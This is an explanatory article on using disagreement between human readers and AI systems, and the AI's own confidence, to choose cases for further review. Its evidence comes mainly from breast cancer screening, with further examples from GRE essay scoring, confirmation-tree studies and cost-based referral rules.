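# Human-AI disagreement as a signal of difficult cases and likely error

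## Two independent judgments and the choice of cases for review

Human-AI disagreement occurs when a person and an AI system judge the same case and give different answers. At least one answer is wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning, and some organisations use it to choose which cases to review before anyone acts on them. Most of the evidence on how well this warning works comes from medical imaging, especially breast screening. The rest comes from essay grading, text classification and forecasting.

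A radiologist reads a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, sees nothing suspicious and clears the woman until her next routine invitation. An AI system analyses the same images and flags an area as a possible cancer. Either the radiologist has missed a cancer or the AI has raised a false alarm, and the disagreement alone does not show which. Base rates favour the radiologist, since only about 1% of the 275,900 screening examinations analysed in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) involved a cancer. But a missed cancer can do far more harm than a second look. The programme can let the radiologist's answer stand, call the woman in for tests, or ask someone else to look at the images before deciding.

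An *independent reading* is a judgment that a human or machine reader makes without seeing the other's answer. *Disagreement* means that the human and the AI give different answers on the same case; medical papers call it discordance. *Escalation* means sending a case to a further reader or test before anyone decides it, and the *trigger* is the rule that picks the cases. *Arbitration* is the review in which one or more readers settle a disputed case. In screening, *recall* means calling a woman back for further examination, but machine-learning papers use the same word for what doctors call sensitivity.

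*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases a reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases the reader clears. Both depend on a *reference standard*, the evidence researchers treat as the truth. Sharma and colleagues counted a cancer when laboratory analysis of tissue or cells confirmed it, and counted a woman as healthy only if a mammogram nearly three years later showed no sign of malignancy. Their cancers included *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after readers judged the previous screen clear.

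The choice of standard can greatly change the measured sensitivity. Sharma and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 74% to 88% for two human readers with arbitration at three British centres, in the year with the fullest follow-up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) also counted cancers found at the next screening round three years later, and reported a sensitivity of 48% for two human readers with arbitration.

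### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes were sending disagreements for further review before AI could read mammograms. In double reading, two trained people examine every woman's images, and disagreement commonly leads to a further review, called arbitration. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) justify arbitration on the grounds that recalling every woman flagged by either reader would add together the false alarms of both. Their pooled estimates from three studies were 83% sensitivity and 96% specificity for double reading with arbitration, compared with 75% and 95% for single reading. The margins of error overlap widely and all three studies used film instead of digital images, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

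Centres differ in how they run the review. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) drew on a trial at 46 English centres, of which 13 gave disputed cases to a third reader and 33 to a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to reduce the recall rate.

Norwegian data show why a centre might review agreed recalls. Norway's programme holds a consensus discussion on every examination that either reader flags. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 487,118 women. Its counts imply that doctors found cancer in about 2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and in about 16% of those whom both had flagged. Roughly five in six agreed flags therefore led to no cancer diagnosis at that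 screening, though the threshold was low, since a score of "probably benign" counted as a flag. Even so, if only disagreement triggers a review, the review misses every *agreed error*, a case on which both parties give the same wrong answer. The European panel found no published studies of consensus review for agreed recalls.

The choice of trigger also determines how much work an AI reader creates. Using past records of 45,602 women from two London centres, Warren and colleagues kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated under each centre's own rule, for both the original human readings and the new human-AI readings. The table shows how many cases went to arbitration, with the share of all women in brackets.

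| Centre and trigger | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1: disputed cases only | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) |
| Centre 2: every case that either reader flags | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |

Arbitrations more than doubled at Centre 1, because the AI disagreed with the first reader far more often than a second human had. They rose by 22% at Centre 2, which already reviewed every flag. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time fell by 36% at Centre 1 and 44% at Centre 2. Every programme has a *review budget*, the share of cases it can escalate, and a trigger that fires too often will exhaust it.

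Readers also seem to adapt to what triggers arbitration. Before arbitration, the two human readers both cleared 93.6% of healthy women at Centre 1 but only 88.8% at Centre 2. After arbitration, the figures were 96.4% and 96.6%. Warren and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the centres' different arbitration practices. This is plausible, since a reader who knows that colleagues will check every recall has less reason to be cautious about recalling women.

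Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), which is no longer in force, said that an arbitrator cannot raise sensitivity but can raise specificity and cut recalls. That is correct when arbitration is compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flags, because an arbitrator who sees only flagged cases can remove flags but not add them. Compared with a single reader, however, second reading with arbitration can raise sensitivity, because the arbitrator can uphold the second reader's flag on a cancer the first reader missed. The single reader is the relevant comparison for the mammogram that the radiologist cleared and the AI flagged.

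All this presumes independent readings, but in English practice the readings were often not independent. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for only 34.2% of the 1,119,191 women whom Cooper and colleagues studied. When the first reader had called for recall, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they were blind to that decision and in 33.0% if they could see it. When the first reader had cleared the woman, blinding made almost no difference to how often the second reader recalled her. Part of the gap may reflect differences between centres, since first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, and they could not have been influenced by a reading that came later. Still, if a second reader goes along with a colleague instead of disagreeing, the case skips arbitration.

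An AI that receives only the images can't be influenced by the radiologist's opinion. The radiologist's reading is also independent only if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Even then, the two may make related mistakes, since both may misread the same faint shadow.

### A machine check on essay scores

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used disagreement with a machine in a similar way. Its e-rater program scores essays from measurable features of the text, such as grammar, word usage and organisation. ETS began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, and *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) contains ETS's own account of the procedure.

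A human rater scores the essay on a six-point scale, and e-rater also scores it, though e-rater's score never counts toward the grade. If the two scores are within 0.5 points of each other, ETS keeps the human's score. If the gap is wider, a second human scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. If the humans differ by more than a point, another human reads the essay.

ETS thus tolerated a smaller gap between human and machine than between two humans. It chose half a point because, at that threshold, no demographic group showed a difference in scores large enough to cause concern. ETS expected 41% of essays on one type of task and 47% on the other to need more than one human score. This still required much less human scoring than having two human raters for every essay.

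E-rater's scores were kept out of the grade because the program scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did. On one type of task in one sample, its scores averaged 3.74, against 3.29 from human raters. ETS researchers suspected that candidates had memorised long stretches of generic, grammatical text, which human raters mark down and the program did not recognise. Averaging the two scores would have carried that bias into the results. More generally, as Zhang (2013) explains in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, using the machine only as a check preserves human judgment of argument and creativity but sacrifices some efficiency and consistency.

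An early test of the check used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. ETS took the score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, as the target and measured how often the score from the other sitting came within half a point of it. This happened 72.9% of the time with one human rater per essay, 75.5% with one human and the machine check, and 76.6% with two humans. The check therefore provided about 70% of the gain from a full second rating. Combining the human and machine scores did best, at 77.7%. Because the target was itself a human score, the test measured consistency with human raters. Essay scoring has no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether those raters were right.

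The check was still in use when Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing it with a combined score. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) includes an e-rater score in its description of essay scoring but no rule about gaps between scores, so the half-point trigger is best treated as a well-documented historical practice.

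### Error, difficulty and benefit

Arguments for escalating disputed cases tend to conflate three claims: that disputed cases are more likely to contain an error, that they are harder, and that escalating them improves the outcome. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

If a question has two possible answers and only one is right, a disagreement between a human and an AI means that exactly one of them is wrong, whereas if they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Essay scores are less clear-cut, since a 4 and a 5 may both be defensible. Knowing that one answer is wrong helps a programme only when it would otherwise have acted on that answer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers 815 women at one screening unit in Northern Ireland on whom two human readers had disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers.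 In those 40 cases the reader who had cleared the woman was wrong, and in most of the others the reader who had flagged her was probably wrong. How much a disagreement should lower trust in the human's answer depends on how likely each party is to be right.

The Norwegian figures give some support to the idea that disputes are more common on harder cases, meaning those that competent readers often get wrong. For 23% of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the case, and the invasive tumours in this group had a median diameter of 11 mm, against 14 mm where both had flagged. Disputes also arise on easy cases, however, when one party has a lapse or a blind spot. Zhang recounts an experiment in which an early version of e-rater gave the top score to a very long essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs. Human raters gave it the lowest possible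 score and presumably found the decision easy. Agreement does not prove that a case is easy, either. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 735 arose in women whom both radiologists had cleared, though many of those tumours may have been invisible at the time.

Whether escalation improves the outcome depends on the next reader or test. In London, recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have given a specificity of 88.2%, and arbitration raised it to 96.8%. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. The arbitrators sometimes had good grounds, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had mapped the tumour's position. In the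 other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer, but the arbitrators decided not to recall the woman.

In Norway, women dismissed after a consensus discussion also had more interval cancers than women whom both radiologists had cleared from the start, about 3.9 versus 1.7 per 1,000. Most of the dismissed women had been discussed because the two radiologists disagreed. The initial flag evidently carried some information that the radiologists did not use in the discussion, although nearly all the women dismissed had no cancer diagnosis before the next round.

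An alternative to using disagreement is to choose cases for review by the AI's own confidence. The system gives each answer a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and sends cases with low scores to a human. For these scores to be accurate, the system needs good *calibration*, a close match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

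## The case for escalating when human and AI disagree

The argument for using disagreement as a trigger rests on a short piece of probability. Take a task with two possible answers, such as recall or no recall. A human answers wrongly with probability *h*, and an AI with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the human makes a mistake by the AI neither more nor less likely. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

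P(disagreement) = *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)

The term *h*(1 − *a*) covers the cases that only the human gets wrong, and *a*(1 − *h*) covers those that only the AI gets wrong. If *h* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.1, the terms are 18% and 8%, so the two disagree on 26% of cases. The human is wrong in 18 of every 26 disputed cases, and the AI in the other 8. They agree on the remaining 74% of cases, and both are wrong in 2 of every 74. Comparing the two answers thus splits a caseload with a 20% human error rate into disputed cases, where the rate is 69%, and agreed cases, where it is 2.7%.

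The same result can be written in odds. Before the comparison, the odds that the human is wrong are *h* to 1 − *h*, here 1 to 4. Disagreement multiplies those odds by the AI's odds of being right, here 9 to 1, which gives 9 to 4. Agreement divides them by the same factor. Disagreement therefore raises the chance of human error whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even if the human is much more accurate than the AI. But the human may still usually be right. A human who errs on 5% of cases, paired with an AI that errs on 20%, is wrong in 17% of disputes, more than three times the usual rate.

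Suppose a programme can have a reviewer check 26% of its cases, and the reviewer's answer replaces the first human's. The reviewer also errs 20% of the time. If the programme picks cases at random, its overall error rate stays at 20%. If it picks the disputed cases, the error rate among them falls from 69% to 20%, and the overall rate falls to 7.2%.

Screening needs a separate calculation for sick and healthy people, because readers err more often on women with cancer than on healthy women. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, with their errors again independent. Among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, they will disagree on about 3 of the women with cancer and 94 of the healthy women. Cancer is then about three times as common among the disputed cases as in the whole group, but 97% of the disputed cases are healthy women.

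### A test for difficulty

In the first example, every case carried a 20% risk of human error and a 10% risk of AI error, so no case was harder than any other. The human error rate was still 69% in the disputed cases, because a dispute occurs only when one party is wrong. A third reader with the same 20% error rate, independent of the other two, would be right on 80% of the disputed cases, just as on the rest.

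A high error rate among disputed cases is therefore no evidence that they are hard. That evidence has to come from someone whose answer did not help create the dispute. If a third, independent reader does worse on disputed cases than on agreed ones, the disputed cases are harder, at least for similar readers.

To see how the test works, suppose difficulty does vary. The human errs on 5% of the easy half of cases and 35% of the hard half, while the AI errs on 2% and 18%. Their average error rates are still 20% and 10%, and their errors are still independent within each half.

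| | All cases equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in dispute | 26% | 24% |
| First human wrong, disputed cases | 69% | 71% |
| Third reader right, disputed cases | 80% | 69% |
| Third reader right, agreed cases | 80% | 83% |
| Both wrong, agreed cases | 2.7% | 4.2% |

The first human's error rate on disputed cases is nearly the same in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but the third reader's accuracy can. The table also shows that escalation is less effective when cases vary in difficulty. The third reader is less reliable on the disputed cases, and more errors are never escalated because the human and the AI both make them.

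Software engineers encountered the same effect when they ran several versions of a program side by side to make systems safer. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently written versions still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every version. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to versions developed by different methods and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. A person and a neural network reach their answers by very different methods, which gives some reason to hope that they find different cases hard, though they can still share errors.

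### The hybrid confirmation tree

Andersen, Analytis and colleagues turned this reasoning into a decision procedure in *Confirmation trees* (2023). Later papers call it the hybrid confirmation tree. It has three steps:

1. A human and an AI each make an independent reading of the case.
2. If the answers match, that answer stands.
3. If they differ, a second human, the *tiebreaker*, judges the case independently, and the tiebreaker's answer is final.

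At least one human therefore backs every final decision, which matters where law or public opinion requires a person to be accountable.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive the accuracy of the procedure. Let *p* be the probability that a human is right and *q* the probability that the AI is right, with all three judgments independent:

Accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

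The term *pq* covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The middle term covers cases where only the first human is right, and the last covers cases where only the AI is right. In both, the tiebreaker sides with whichever is right. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.9, the terms are 0.72, 0.064 and 0.144, which add up to 92.8% accuracy, compared with 80% for the human alone and 90% for the AI alone.

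This equals the accuracy of a majority vote among the first human, the AI and the tiebreaker. Once the first two votes match, a third cannot change the result, so the tree uses a third vote only when it will decide the outcome. The two methods give the same answer in every case, whether or not the errors are independent. The average number of human judgments per case is 1 plus the probability of disagreement, or 1.26 in the example. A majority vote among three equally skilled humans, with the third consulted only when the first two differ, would average 2.32 human judgments per case and be right 89.6% of the time.

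Whether the tree also beats the AI alone depends on how reliable two humans are when they agree, because the tree departs from the AI's answer only when both humans reject it. Two independent humans who each err 20% of the time will both be wrong in 5.9% of the cases on which they agree, so the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI errs more often than that. With an AI that errs on 3% of cases, the tree would err on 5%. Variation in difficulty raises the 5.9% threshold, because two humans are more likely to be wrong together on hard cases. In the example with an easy half and a hard half, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

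### Six datasets against a human majority

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets with known correct answers. Two each contained 100 images of skin lesions, which about 150 dermatologists had judged for melanoma. Of the other four, one covered deepfake videos, one covered predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and two covered geopolitical forecasting questions. The researchers simulated the procedure using answers that people had already given without AI help. For each case, they formed every possible pair of humans, put the machine's answer between them and recorded what the tree would have decided.

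The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote on all six datasets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets, and the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat majority votes among 15 people. The researchers chose the machine's threshold for a positive answer to maximize the tree's accuracy, which could have inflated its advantage, but the advantage held when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

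The threshold also lets an organisation control which kind of error it makes. If the machine flags every case, the tree clears a case only when both humans clear it. If the machine flags nothing, the tree flags a case only when both humans flag it. Settings in between trade missed cases against false alarms, and each produces a different number of disputes that the organisation must pay to resolve.

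On all six datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. This weakens the earlier result in *Confirmation trees*, which had reported that the tree outperformed both experts and algorithms at diagnosing skin lesions. The new result fits the formula, since the humans' errors overlapped too much for two humans to correct a stronger machine reliably. The machines were also weak by current standards. The rearrest model was a regression on age and number of prior crimes, and one set of forecasts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 language model. With better AI, the tree's lead in accuracy over a human vote should grow, and so should the AI's lead over the tree. The case for the tree then depends on whether a human must approve the decision, and on whether the AI will perform as well in practice as it did in testing.

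### Ten datasets against AI advice

Most organisations that use AI for such decisions show its answer to a person, who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with that arrangement on ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists classified growths in videos of the bowel, and members of the public judged product reviews, news headlines, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest.

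The tree was more accurate on all ten. The pooled gain was 4.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3, though the difference was close to zero for beer reviews. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases according to the paper's results section, but the accompanying table lists a low of 20%, for expert endoscopists.

The gain arose because people often reject correct advice that contradicts them. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker, who had not committed to an answer and did not know the AI's, was correct in 71% of these cases. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the advised person kept the right answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker found it only 47% of the time. The tree gained more than it lost because the AI was right in most disputes.

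Giving people explanations or similar aids along with the AI's advice did not generally make them as accurate as the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 such comparisons and about equal in two. It was less accurate in the other three, which all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, compared with 87% for the AI. The disagreement formula gives a rate of 49% for those two accuracies, which matches the observed rate. These disagreements arose mainly because the humans were guessing, and a tiebreaker's answer could not help much because it was barely better than a coin toss.

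Berger and colleagues also report enough to estimate error rates in disputed and agreed cases, and to apply the test for difficulty. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases it disagreed with the first human and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. The rest of the table comes from subtraction. The results are calculated from rounded model estimates, and the paper does not report them itself.

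| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI agree (share of all cases) | 56% | 10% | 66% |
| Human and AI disagree (share of all cases) | 21% | 13% | 34% |
| Tiebreaker right, disputed cases | 71% | 47% | 62% |

In disputed cases the first human was wrong 62% of the time (21 out of 34) and the AI 38% of the time. In agreed cases both were wrong about 15% of the time (10 out of 66). Human error was about four times as common when the AI disagreed, so disagreement was a useful warning. But the error rate in agreed cases was far higher than the 2.7% in the idealised example. Both were wrong in 10% of all cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent at the same overall error rates.

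The tiebreakers came from the same pool of people as the first humans, so their accuracy over all cases should also be about 69%. On disputed cases it was 62%, which implies about 73% on agreed cases. The disputed cases were harder for people, though only moderately. The difficulty was concentrated in the disputes that the AI got wrong, where tiebreakers were right less than half the time. Where the AI was right and the first human wrong, tiebreakers did about as well as on the average case. Many of those disputes probably came from a lapse by the first human.

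These estimates are rough. The same arithmetic puts the tree's advantage over AI advice at about 3.5 points instead of the reported 4.45, so rounding and modelling can shift a result by about a point. Pooling the tasks is a more serious problem, because disputes were most common in tasks that people did badly, such as spotting fake reviews. Part of the apparent difficulty of disputed cases therefore comes from differences between tasks, and a hospital can't use the pooled figures to determine whether its disputed scans are harder than its other scans.

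The scoring of uncertain answers also affects the counts. In the bowel videos, the researchers scored "uncertain" as wrong for both humans and AI, so a case on which both were unsure could count as an agreed error, although a sensible clinic would review it. For the headlines, they scored the language model as wrong whenever it was unsure, as it was for 65% of the true headlines. An AI's report of uncertainty is already a reason to escalate, but this scoring turned some of those reports into disagreements or agreed errors.

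The tree's 4.45-point advantage over advice may come partly from extra human effort, since the tree required between 1.2 and 1.5 human judgments per case and advice requires only one. Neither paper tested giving the same number of extra judgments to the cases on which the AI was least confident. Their results support keeping the first two judgments independent and bringing in another person when those judgments conflict, but they don't show whether disagreement selects better cases than the AI's confidence would.

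### Why the tiebreaker should be the senior person

Because the tree is a majority vote, the order in which the humans judge affects their workload but not the tree's accuracy. In the earlier example, the human errs on 20% of cases and the AI on 10%. If a senior colleague who also errs on 10% joins them, the tree is right 95.4% of the time whether the senior colleague reads first or breaks ties. The senior colleague has to judge every case as first reader, but only 26% of cases as tiebreaker.

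*Beyond AI advice* offers some evidence that a strong tiebreaker makes a large difference. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their accuracy without AI. For the weakest group, the tree was 17 percentage points more accurate than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the top group. The gain was 9.3 points with a tiebreaker from the middle group, but the tree was about a point less accurate than advice with one from the weakest group. Even people in the top group gained 5.6 points from a top-group tiebreaker.

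These gains are probably overstated. The ranking used the same unaided answers as the tree, so someone who happened to do well on those cases counted as a strong tiebreaker for them. Some participants had judged only about 15 skin lesions, so luck could have greatly affected their ranking. The groups also reflect measured accuracy, which a senior job title does not guarantee.

Hospitals already reserve this role for experienced staff. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish screening programme in which the most experienced screening radiologist settles disagreements between two radiologists. That radiologist can see both earlier decisions and may have made one of them, so the arrangement lacks the independence that the tree's formula assumes. Seniority may make up for this, depending on how well senior reviewers settle disputes.

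### The AI as supporting reader in breast screening

Medical researchers have tested procedures similar to the tree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a system in which an AI and a human both read photographs of the back of the eye, and disagreements go to arbitration. This system required much less human reading than one with two human readers, and its accuracy was comparable in some settings.

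Replacing the second reader with an AI sent many more cases to arbitration in the London screening records and raised the share from 3.3% to 12.3% in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) proposes counting the AI as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human. When it disagrees, a second human reads the mammogram, and the case then follows the clinic's normal double-reading procedure, including any arbitration.

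The researchers simulated this design on 280,594 past examinations from seven sites in the UK and Hungary. The AI disagreed with the first reader on 35,199 of them, or 13%, so the other 87% needed no second human reading. Arbitration was needed in 5,056 cases, or 2%. On every screening measure, the design was either better than human double reading or within a preset margin of it. The AI's maker funded the study, according to an earlier conference abstract, Kheiron Medical Technologies' *Safe and effective integration of AI as supporting reader in double reading* (2022).

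The supporting-reader design gives the AI less power than the tree does. When a second human sides with the AI against the first, the tree settles the case in the AI's favor, while the supporting-reader design sends it to arbitration. If every disagreement between two humans went to arbitration, the arbitration count implies that the second human sided with the first, and against the AI, in at least 86% of disputes. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, by contrast, the figures imply that tiebreakers sided with the AI in about 64% of disputes.

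The rarity of cancer probably explains much of the difference, since most disputes in screening concern healthy women. Some second readers may also have seen the first reader's decision, which could have drawn them towards agreement. Second readers could often see it in the English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied. Either way, most second readings prompted by human-AI disagreement in screening will confirm the first reader's answer, and their value depends on the few that catch a missed cancer.

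The simulation has an acknowledged weakness. The second readers' recorded answers came from ordinary screening sessions with a normal mix of cases, but under the new design they would read only disputed ones. A reader who knows that every case is disputed might flag more of them, or might get used to dismissing the AI's false alarms, and past records cannot show which would happen.

The more recent *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) used new examinations but still simulated this part of the workflow. A Scottish screening service read the mammograms of 10,889 women in the usual way while an AI ran in the background, with its output hidden from the readers during routine reading. In the simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. This reduced workload by 44% and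 recalls by 5.8%, and would have missed one of the 106 cancers that routine double reading found.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated a more cautious trigger, in which the AI replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman. A second human reviewed agreed recalls as well as disputes. With the AI set to flag more cases, this version saved less work (37%) but cut recalls more, by 12.2%, and still detected all 106 cancers. The AI's threshold differed between the two simulations, so the comparison is not exact, but the larger fall in recalls is some evidence for reviewing agreed recalls as well as disputes. Three-year follow-up, which would reveal cancers missed by both these designs and routine reading, was not yet available.

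## The case for escalating when the AI is unsure

Every procedure in the previous section needs a person to judge every case, because nobody can know whether a human and an AI disagree until both have answered. A confidence score is available as soon as the AI has run, so an organisation can let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send only the rest to people. This workflow is known as *decision referral*. It suits screening programmes, because about 99 in every 100 women screened have no cancer and most human readings only confirm that.

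An organisation can also set this trigger to match its review capacity. A clinic that can review 15% of its cases ranks them by confidence and reviews the bottom 15%. It has less control over the number of disagreements, which depends on the answers the human and the AI give. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an AI scored 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them showing cancer, from 1 to 10. If radiologists had read only those scoring above 5, they would have had 47% less to read but left 7% of the cancers unread. With a cut-off of 2, they would have had 17% less to read and left 1% of the cancers unread.

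Low AI confidence can also flag errors that the human and the AI share, which a disagreement trigger always misses. Suppose a radiologist and an AI would both clear a woman with a faint tumour. If the AI's confidence in that answer is barely above chance, a confidence trigger escalates the case. Sending it to the same radiologist wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake, so the case needs a second reader or a different kind of test.

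### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow set out the standard rule for when a system should refer a case instead of answering. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) formulates it as referring a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from referral.

Suppose a wrong answer costs £100 and a review costs £20. If the AI is 90% likely to be right, answering has an expected cost of £10, so the AI should decide. If it is 70% likely to be right, the expected cost is £30, so a person should review the case. The break-even point is 80%. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and let a review cost a fraction *c* of what an error costs. The rule is then:

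- answer yes if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- answer no if *p* is below *c*
- refer the case if *p* lies between the two.

Screening needs a separate loss for each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 50, and a review as 0.1. If a woman's probability of cancer is *p*, clearing her has an expected loss of 50*p* and recalling her has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.2% and 90%. The AI should therefore clear a woman by itself only if her risk is below 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% average.

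These calculations depend on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. If the AI reports 90% confidence on a batch of cases but gets only 70% of them right, the rule in the first example accepts them all at an apparent cost of £10 each. The true cost is £30 each, which is more than reviewing them would have cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, which most of the systems in this section use.

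The probabilities do not have to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a break-even point of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A clinic with a fixed review budget needs only the ranking of cases, which stays the same if every score is inflated in the same way. The clinic would then misjudge how many errors remain, but it would still review the same cases as it would with accurate scores.

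### Two thresholds and a safety net

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated decision referral on past examinations from the German national programme. Their AI gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and clears women who score below a lower threshold. A "safety net" treats examinations above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides on those between the two thresholds without seeing the AI's result. In the proposed clinical version, a radiologist would also read the examinations above the upper threshold, and would see a warning only after rating them normal or benign.

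The researchers set the thresholds on one group of women and tested them on others, with 82,851 of the test examinations coming from two sites that had supplied no training data. In their main setting, 97% of cancers in the first group scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. The table shows the results at the two new sites for this setting and two of the alternatives.

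| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, saving the most work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, finding the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist, but letting it decide only the cases where it was confident improved the overall result. Its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sick person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those where it was confident.

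The lower threshold increased specificity, because a radiologist cannot raise a false alarm about a woman the AI has already cleared. The safety net must account for the entire gain in sensitivity, because automatic clearing can only lower sensitivity, by missing cancers the radiologist would have found, and referral leaves the radiologist's answer unchanged. Although the system was designed around confidence, it relied on disagreement to find extra cancers. In the proposed clinical version, the safety net is triggered only when the AI is confident of cancer and the radiologist has seen nothing suspicious.

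The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning and every automatic clearance. This probably overstates the benefit of the safety net, since Berger and colleagues found that people often reject correct AI advice. The data also included only cancers found by the original screening. Radiologists' sensitivity was therefore measured as a share of the cancers that double reading had detected, and the AI's results did not reflect whether it caught or missed interval cancers. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study.

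### Eight measures of uncertainty

An AI's confidence in its estimate of cancer risk can be measured separately from the estimate itself. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch system that does this. Sarah Verboom, who led the work at Radboud University Medical Center, says the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to certainty because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

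Her team tested eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The final strategy used the entropy of the mean malignancy score in the most suspicious region of the image. Entropy is highest when a probability is one half and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If the uncertainty is low, the AI clears or recalls the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual.

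The dataset included 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team chose thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the examinations. The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

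The AI was less accurate on the examinations that the uncertainty measure marked as uncertain, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.96 on the certain ones. Cancer was not more common in the uncertain group, which had 8.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations compared with 9.8 per 1,000 in the certain group, a difference within the margin of error. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result.

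Of the cancers found in the original screening, the AI would have missed only one when it was certain. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist cleared her, the second flagged her, and arbitration led to her recall. Comparing the AI with the first radiologist would not have caught her cancer either, because both would have cleared her.

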